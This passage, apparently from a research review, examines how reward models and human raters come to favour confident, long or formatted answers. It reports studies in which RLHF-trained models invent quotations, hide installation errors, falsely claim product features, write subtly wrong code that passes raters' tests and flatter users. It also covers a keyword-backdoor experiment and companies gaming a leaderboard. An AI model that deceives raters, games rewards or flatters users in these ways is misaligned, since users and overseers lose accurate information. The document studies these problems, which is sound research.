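Crowdworkers marked errors least often in the authoritative answers, which actually contained errors most often. The samples are small, so the differences between the researchers' own rates are uncertain, but the elevenfold gap in the last row is too large to be chance. In ratings by separate groups of crowdworkers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This correlation alone does not prove a bias, since good answers may also sound more assertive.

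Hosking and colleagues did not test a reward model on these answers. A reward model trained on such judgments would have little chance to learn about errors the raters missed, and would learn that confident answers usually get high ratings. The study has only limited evidence that this happens in RLHF. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but the models also differed in other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

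### From a tilt in the labels to a rule in the model

Raters' mistakes cannot explain why a reward model favours features that people dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for an explanation in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was structured, it was labelled as the better answer 65.5% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward lead of log(65.5/34.5), or 0.64 points.

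Suppose a reward model learns exactly this bonus. For two otherwise equal answers, it correctly predicts that about a third of raters will prefer the plain one. But it always gives the structured answer a higher score, so best-of-n always selects it. Best-of-n therefore exaggerates the raters' preference, even though the reward model predicts that preference accurately.

How strongly raters favour an answer in each pair also matters. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model that fits raters' choices perfectly gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when the agreeing answer's log-odds of winning, averaged over such pairs, are positive. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreeing answers win 54% of the votes, but the reward model scores them lower on average because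 the near-unanimous rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine, bringing the average log-odds to −0.09.

A reward model can also learn to favour a feature by accident. In the training data, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer contained it. When jargon was almost the only difference, people chose the answer with jargon 20.9% of the time. Perhaps the answers with jargon in the training data often also contained more knowledge.

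In an invented example, raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair uses jargon. In 60 pairs, the answer with jargon is also more knowledgeable, and raters choose it 48 times. In the other 40, the answers are equally knowledgeable, and raters choose the one with jargon only 8 times. The answer with jargon therefore wins 56 of 100 comparisons, even though raters dislike jargon. A reward model that can detect knowledge can learn that jargon makes raters less likely to choose an answer. A model that can detect only jargon will score answers that use it log(56/44), or 0.24 points, higher.

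*Alignment Tampering* deliberately creates a correlation between a keyword and answer quality. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When people ranked answers in a survey that used the same procedure, the shares were 36.05% and 1.31%.

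When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs. The labels showed which answer had won but not why, so the reward model learned the opposite preference. PPO then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

Best-of-16 raised the share of answers containing the keyword "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2% even when those answers were only slightly better, but it did not raise the share when they were no better. In another test, only 5% of the preference data favoured the keyword, and the rest came from HH-RLHF. Best-of-n with a reward model trained on this mixture amplified the keyword about as much as in the original experiment. The researchers also used best-of-n to amplify more harmful habits, such as promoting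 a brand or making sexist claims.

The researchers built this link into their policy, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. They also used PPO to train two models without the link against reward models that had learned to favour the keyword. The keyword's frequency rose much less, from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Still, accidental links occur in real feedback, as with the goodbyes that Meta's reward model learned to favour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that if raters reward agreement with many valid claims, a reward model may similarly learn to reward agreement in general.

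Reward models probably favour longer answers partly because raters do and partly by accident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the labels. Raters may choose these answers because they contain more information. When Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs differed mainly in length, people usually chose the shorter version, while reward models usually scored the longer one higher. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model likewise undervalued improvements that shortened a summary. People sometimes reject longer answers in ordinary use too, and *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such votes to test reward models.

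If a reward model has learned to favour a feature by accident, training it on examples where the rejected answer has that feature should help. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such examples from pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and kept the original preference. For each feature, they retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples, mostly of this kind. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

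Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness, by 17 for jargon and by about 3 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Only the changes for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The pattern still makes sense, because the new labels penalise a feature whether or not people like it. This brings the model closer to people on jargon and can move it further away on lists.

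### Sorting the features

It is easier to find out whether people share a reward model's preference than whether the preference is a mistake. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and agreeing with a user who is right is not an exploit. The table therefore classifies each feature by its effect in answers that the feature does not improve.

| Feature | Kind | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
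| False claims in a confident tone | Shared exploit | Strong for people; indirect for reward models, which Hosking and colleagues did not test |
| Persuasive support for a user's false belief | Shared exploit | Moderate: Sharma and colleagues found that people and a reward model both did worse on harder misconceptions |
| Lists and similar structure | Shared exploit | Strong that people and reward models both like them; weak that either is mistaken |
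| Agreement in general | Amplified preference | Moderate: labels lean slightly towards it, but the lean varies by dataset |
| Length | Amplified preference | Strong: people and reward models made different choices in two studies |
| Jargon | Amplified preference | Moderate: it won slightly more often in the training data, but people disliked it in controlled pairs |
| A keyword that accompanies good answers | Amplified preference | Strong, but from a policy built to produce the effect |
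| Vagueness | Reward-model artifact | Moderate: the raters were three of the researchers, and ordinary raters might be less strict |
| Gibberish or missing punctuation | Reward-model artifact | Strong: Bukharin and colleagues' annotators rejected most such outputs |

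## Does training against a reward model make people approve wrong answers?

In most studies of shared biases, researchers prepared the answers that people and reward models judged. Such studies can show which mistakes both overlook, but not whether training makes a policy produce more of them. Wen and colleagues tested this directly by training policies on two tasks with known answers and counting how often people approved wrong outputs before and after training. They did not instruct the policies to deceive, whereas researchers in the earlier sycophancy experiment on misconceptions had asked a model for deceptive answers.

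### Two tasks with an answer key

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. The answer key came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

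The researchers trained both 7-billion-parameter policies on example answers and then with PPO. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about questions like those in the task, and a general one, trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The rule imitates raters but was not trained on their choices, so only the reading task tests a learned reward model.

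The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task through Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept 35 after a trial. They dropped people who were wrong too often, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. The raters had three minutes per question, with the passage on their screen. For the programming task, the researchers kept 10 of 20 students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

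Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task, they earned between $1 for a fully confident mistake and $9 for a fully confident correct verdict. They therefore had more reason to look for mistakes than someone who votes on chatbot answers for free.

### More approval, but not more correct answers

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
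|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, about 100 per experiment. With one verdict per output, chance would typically move the difference between two such rates by about 7 points, so the increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be accidental.

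The first two columns also show which outputs received the extra approval. If correctness stays the same, approval can rise only if raters approve more wrong outputs, which raises their error rate, or reject fewer correct ones, which lowers it. In the programming experiment, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the two reading experiments, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by about 11 and 8 percentage points. With the task-specific reward model, raters also rejected more correct answers.

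Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible or lazy raters could explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more errors on the trained policy's outputs than on the original policy's. On the reading questions, raters used the full three minutes for both policies' outputs. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

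### How the wrong answers became convincing

Both the starting model and the trained policy invented evidence for their answers to reading questions. The starting model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained policy's seemed to support its answer. When asked about open-access journals, for example, the policy presented made-up statistics as quotations, and a rater replied that the statement and figures showed the answer was correct. The policy also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer.

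The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model stuck to one option more consistently, and its mistakes in causal reasoning were harder to see.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, though those tests were not part of its training. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained policy also wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated branches. Raters struggled to follow it and relied on their tests instead. Many raters looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained policy made fewer of these mistakes.

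An earlier detection method, a small classifier (or probe) that reads a model's internal activations, did not reliably detect the wrong programs either. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained policy.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. One was that the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but never the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text.

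The policy received a passage, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. For 86% to 88% of questions, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage did not contain enough information to determine the answer. In the critics' own runs, each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. With the original settings, the reward again rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to about 70%.

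To separate the effect of the passages from the other changes, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing. They report no reward hacking in this run either, but they define reward hacking as a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy. That definition excludes a policy that earns more reward through better rhetoric while its accuracy stays the same, which is close to what the original paper reports. The run is therefore better evidence that the missing passages kept accuracy low than that their absence was harmless with a newer model.

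The critics found a milder problem in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

They did not rerun the task-specific or programming experiments or repeat the human study. They don't dispute the general risk, and they accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in deployed systems. They object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training on annotators' labels does so.

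### Was the flaw part of the design?

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of Chandna and colleagues' post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. They said they had meant to study flawed supervision, and that withholding the passage simulated raters who have no time to check a long article. They added that common training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may face the same problem. They still considered the deception unintended, because they had not rewarded anything they knew would mislead the human raters.

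They also called their work a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. A commenter on the post objected that the paper had presented its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and that later papers had cited it as a natural example. This objection seems right. An appendix table omits the passage from the listed inputs of both the reward model and the policy, so readers could not have worked out the design from the table.

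The argument about realism is partly right, because raters often approve answers without checking them against a source, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn which unchecked answers get approved. But this reward model could not look up even one quotation, which a hurried rater can do. The people in the final test had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the raters it was supposed to stand in for.

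### Ordinary training and badly informed judges

The critique weakens the human study's evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a policy better at getting wrong answers approved. It has much less effect on the study's evidence for a separate claim, that people who have the passage can be fooled by arguments a policy learned from a reward model that had no access to the passage.

A reward model without access to the passage scores right and wrong answers nearly the same when their arguments are equally smooth. Training against it can hardly improve accuracy, but it can still make the arguments sound better. When the critics supplied the passages, the policy could earn reward by answering correctly, and it learned to do so.

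The critics' repaired run does not show whether false approval would also have disappeared, because no human raters judged its answers. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in that run, while approval of wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original human study. Wrong answers that raters approve would then fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%. Users would be misled less often overall, but any given wrong answer would be harder to catch. To find out whether this happens, people would need to judge the wrong answers from the repaired run.

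### Could something else explain the human results?

Each question in the reading task has only two options, so whenever the starting model and the trained policy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer to the same question, and only their arguments differed. The 24-point increase in false approval must therefore come from the arguments. Differences in question difficulty can't explain it, and neither can the policy's tendency to repeat one letter.

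To test whether the arguments had become more convincing merely because reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, Wen and colleagues trained policies with correct answers as the only reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the imitation rewards. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. Optimisation alone therefore did not produce the larger rise, which required a reward that favoured convincing arguments.

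But rewarding correct answers can also make outputs harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. So a fall in raters' accuracy does not prove that the policy learned to exploit raters. In the control for the programming task, though, raters became more confident and better calibrated, so the unreadable code there probably did not come from rewarding correct programs.

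Training may have increased approval of wrong answers to reading questions partly by removing warning signs. The small starting model contradicted itself and invented irrelevant evidence, so raters could tell that something was wrong. A policy could lose these signs just by learning to write coherent arguments, without learning any special trick. Its wrong answers would still fool both the reward model and people. But a model that already writes coherently would improve less in this way, so the increase may be smaller for current models.

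In programming, the mix of mistakes may have changed while raters judged each kind of mistake as before. In a made-up example, raters approve 10% of wrong programs that fail on easy inputs and 60% of those that fail only on hard ones. If 60% of wrong programs fail on easy inputs, raters approve 30% of all wrong programs. If training reduces the share that fail on easy inputs to 25%, raters approve 47.5%. These approval rates almost match the measured ones, although the raters in the example get no worse at spotting either kind of mistake.

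If this explanation is right, some of the wrong programs had improved, because they now worked on simple inputs. But improvement can't be the full explanation. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained policy's program passed all the tests that the rater wrote, even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

Because of the time limit, the result also applies less broadly. At an ordinary reading speed, raters could get through only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,700 words) in three minutes. Even with the starting model, they were wrong on more than 40% of questions, not much better than guessing. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong on 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The people who set the answer key had no time limit, so the same arguments would presumably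 fool fewer people who read carefully.

The scoring method may have slightly inflated the increase in approval of wrong answers. Raters could give 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% confidence that an output was correct, and the researchers counted only the top two as approval, so a small shift from 50% to 75% counts as a new approval. For programs, most of the increase in approval of wrong outputs was at 75%. On the reading task, however, more raters were 100% confident in wrong answers, which is a larger change of mind.

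Even allowing for these alternatives, the human data support the limited claim that a policy trained against a poorly informed reward model can learn arguments that fool better-informed people who are short of time. The arguments' effect transferred from the reward model to raters, but nobody had trained that reward model to resist exploits. The data do not show how often a normal reward model would teach a policy such arguments.

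### Raters who see only part of the situation

Even a reward model that predicts people's judgments perfectly can teach a policy to mislead them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who observe only part of what an AI system does. It assumes that a rater forms a belief about the hidden part and chooses between outputs by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns how good each output looks to the rater, so its optimal policy is the one that looks best.

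In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Some invented values show how hiding errors can be rewarded. A successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1, because the user loses time before noticing. Half of all attempts fail. A user who sees neither an error nor a confirmation thinks there is an even chance that the installation worked, so the user estimates the value of a silent result as 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.

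| Assistant | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hides errors | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user would choose silence over a visible error about 88% of the time. The reward model would learn this preference correctly, and the policy would learn to hide errors. With these values, though, hiding errors increases the reward only if the user thinks the chance of success after silence is higher than one in six.

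Lang and colleagues define an output's overestimation error as the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse. Only one of the two can be above zero for a given output. Averaged over a policy's outputs, this gives

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The policy that looks best has at least as high an apparent value as the policy that is truly best, and at most as high a true value. Unless the two tie on both, the policy that looks best has a larger gap between apparent and true value, so it must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. Higher overestimation is harmful when it makes the policy look better, which is the deceptive inflation that Emmons, one of the researchers, described in his interview. Lower underestimation can also be harmful, in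 a way the researchers call overjustification. People get a more accurate idea of the policy's good work, but what the policy does to achieve this makes the work less valuable overall, as when an assistant fills the screen with unnecessarily detailed logs.

The same equation applies to the counts of right and wrong answers. If each output is either right or wrong and raters either approve or reject it, overestimation is the share of outputs they wrongly approve and underestimation is the share they wrongly reject. Approval of the programming policy rose by 14.3 points without a matching rise in correctness, and almost all of the change was overestimation.

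The theorem describes the policy that looks best to the rater, but it does not predict how close training will come to that policy or how large the errors will be. It also assumes a single rater with stable preferences who chooses sensibly given what they believe. Still, it identifies one reason the same outputs can fool both the reward model and people, even when the reward model is well trained. In the reading experiment, the problem was nearly the opposite, because the reward model had less information than the people it imitated.

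The gap would close if the user knew exactly how the assistant behaved, because the user would no longer take silence as a sign of success. Lang and colleagues also show that developers can sometimes work out what raters value from their choices, if the developers know what the raters can see and what the raters believe about the rest. In other realistic cases, several sets of values fit the same choices, and even unlimited feedback does not determine which set is right.

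### Advice that people later regretted

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, extended the question to advice that people can judge only later. They trained a chatbot to advise shoppers who could not see important features of the products. A larger language model played the customer and provided the training feedback. It rated the chatbot either right after the conversation or, in a version called hindsight simulation, after learning whether the product met the customer's requirements.

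As Llama 2 was trained with PPO on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked. For example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, though neither was.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people, with half using each version. Each participant needed a product that met a requirement, asked the chatbot about products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

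| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. So on average, people who used the first chatbot did worse than if they had bought nothing, yet they initially rated it as highly as people rated the better one. Their initial ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their choices.

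This result supports the finding that people approve of misleading outputs, but it does not repeat the reading experiment. The study with people used DPO, which trains a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and a language model supplied the preferences. Participants did not try the chatbot as it was before either kind of training, so the comparison shows that the timing of feedback matters, but not how much worse training on immediate ratings made the original model.

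The shoppers also had less chance to catch a false claim than the raters on the reading task. They could not see the features, so no amount of time would have helped. They needed to know the outcome before they rated the advice. Their situation is close to the one that Lang and colleagues describe.

### Exploits of a judge that keeps improving

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a "sneaky" model, rewarding it for incorrect solutions that convinced a smaller language model, the verifier. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions, including those from earlier rounds, labelled by whether the final answer was correct. Later verifiers were harder to fool.

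In early rounds, successful wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that did not match the words of the problem. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution still caught a fairly high share of the wrong ones, but the share fell from round to round. The researchers warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

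Retraining the reward model removed its crude weaknesses, and the wrong solutions that still succeeded were increasingly ones that people missed too. With a fixed reward model, by contrast, those weaknesses remain throughout training, and late exploits should look stranger to people than early ones. Similarly, attacks that fooled the robust image classifiers influenced people more than attacks on ordinary networks did.

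## Do stylistic habits learned in training win votes from real users?

Researchers hired most of the raters in the experiments described so far, and some paid them extra for correct verdicts. Ordinary users ask their own questions, and nobody pays them to check the answers. Their votes still matter, because AI companies advertise their places on public leaderboards and use customers' reactions to decide what to release. If a habit learned in training wins a model more of these votes, the habit also appeals to people outside the laboratory, but that doesn't establish whether it has fooled them.

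### From votes to ratings

The best-known public vote takes place on Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's votes, lists the four possible verdicts: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the visitor.

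A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. It is the same formula that developers use to train reward models, except that it gives one number β to each language model instead of one score to each answer:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B)

The site multiplies the β values by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) to put them on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points then corresponds to winning 64% of votes.

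In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters' judgments. This is some evidence that visitors mostly vote for better answers, but agreement on average offers limited reassurance once developers tune models to win votes.

### Taking style out of the rating

In 2024 many users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The research organisation behind the site suspected that length and formatting were part of the reason. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds the stylistic differences between the two answers to the formula:

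P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values measure how much longer answer A is than answer B and how many more headings, lists and pieces of bold text it contains. Each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning, and the γ and β values are estimated together from the votes. A model's β then reflects how it would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

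LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. It then normalises the result so that the coefficients can be compared.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
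| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.25 means that if two models are equally strong but one writes answers longer by one unit of the normalised measure, the longer answers win sigmoid(0.25), or 56%, of the votes. This advantage equals about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, while a one-unit difference in lists equals about 5. The coefficient for lists is much larger when the formula leaves out length, because answers with lists also tend to be long.

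Even these modest effects moved some models many places in the overall ranking, because many models had similar ratings. The table shows some of these changes. Models share a rank if the votes showed no clear difference between them.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
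| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, also found that longer answers tended to win on its own leaderboard, where people compare two answers during an ordinary conversation. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With controls for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth.

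### What the length coefficient measures

Voters may favor longer answers because, outside an experiment, those answers often contain more information. That could explain why the coefficient for length is positive even though people usually chose the shorter answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' paired tests. LMSYS similarly warns that its own formula can't separate length from quality when a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

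Style control can therefore correct too much when a model earns votes by explaining its answers properly, because the formula attributes part of that success to length and lowers the model's rating. It can also correct too little, since a confident tone or an invented source wins votes without changing any of the four measures.

Formatting shows the opposite pattern. People strongly preferred structured answers in the paired tests, yet lists and headings have small coefficients in the arena. When two answers contain nearly the same information, people may have only the layout to choose by, but in most arena battles the answers also differ in many other ways.

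In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone, using a language model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. With length and formatting included in the formula, though, the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. Much of the very positive answers' lead therefore probably came from their other features or from the models that wrote them. The coefficient for emojis was almost exactly zero.

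One of LMArena's examples shows why such figures are hard to interpret. The prompt is a riddle that asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The sample answer for negative tone begins by telling the user that part of the question was unnecessary, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when the correct answer is one. A visitor who voted against this answer may have disliked the tone or noticed the mistake.

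Voters prefer very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

Style control has since become normal practice on the site. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the web search ranking would go back to the plain Bradley-Terry formula while the staff studied how style works there, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. The site still publishes a style-controlled ranking of text models. When a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* in 2026 that the public data lacked a recent model, the staff added it. In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections to the formula for several rankings, one of them for a bias towards the answer on the left.

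### Llama 4 Maverick

If style is worth 40 points or more, a developer has a reason to tune for it. In April 2025, Meta launched the Llama 4 models and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That score put the experimental version in second place, but people could only download a different version of Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

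LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', and they often included emoticons. LMArena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and LMArena promised to update its own rules (reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, 2025).

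A Meta spokesperson called the Llama 4 version on LM Arena a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena", according to AINews. The rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". But readers had no notice that the scored model differed from the one they could download. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test sets.

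The gap of 30 places is good evidence that tuning a model for conversation can win votes, but weaker evidence of how it does so. With style control, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, so length and formatting explain at most a small part of its success. LMArena's correction for tone and emojis lowered it further. The rest could come from habits that neither correction covers, or from better answers. Meta did not explain how it trained the experimental version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it learned these habits from a reward model. The ranks also don't show which version made more mistakes.

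Rankings can also exaggerate differences between models. The Decoder notes that many models had similar scores, and that an older Qwen model ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time.

### Private tests on real voters

A developer who tests several versions of a model on the arena can use the votes to choose among them, without a reward model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies did this on a large scale. They identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the site between January and March 2025, just before the launch of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions that did badly. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

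Publishing only the best of n scores is best-of-n sampling applied to models instead of answers. To measure the part of the gain that comes from luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. This 38-point gap is about the same size as the effect of a one-unit difference in length.

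In a published reply, Arena's organisers object that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. They are right, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck. How much it benefits depends on the number of votes. Each copy's margin was roughly 21 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 22 points too high on average. Arena estimates an excess of 11 points for 50 models with 3,000 votes each.

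Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger gains, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage of the paper and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena replies that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary, and that they chose this figure arbitrarily. Nobody outside Arena can determine how large the advantage was without the private models' real scores.

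Arena also argues that luck disappears as new visitors vote, so any lasting gain must come from real improvements to the model. New votes do average out the luck, but Arena is assuming that whatever voters prefer is an improvement. If visitors tend to believe confident answers, the next 3,000 visitors will probably believe them too.

The researchers also tested how much a company could gain from arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples.

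| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, and the win rate is against Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models did much better on prompts like the arena's but no better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Arena replies that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment contains no human votes. Singh and colleagues had defended this choice by citing the 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard rankings and the arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models, and it could weaken once a developer trains for the test, just as a reward model's accuracy falls on the outputs of a policy trained against it.

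The experiment also does not isolate the effect of style. Visitors often repeat questions, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A model trained on arena data may win partly because its training included some of the same questions.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions before release. If a company wants a score at launch for a model it tested on the site beforehand, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena marks a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. It also gives companies conversation data from the tests to help them improve their models, so they can still learn what visitors like.

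### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings can be part of the training reward as well as a way to rank models on a leaderboard. OpenAI used them this way in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

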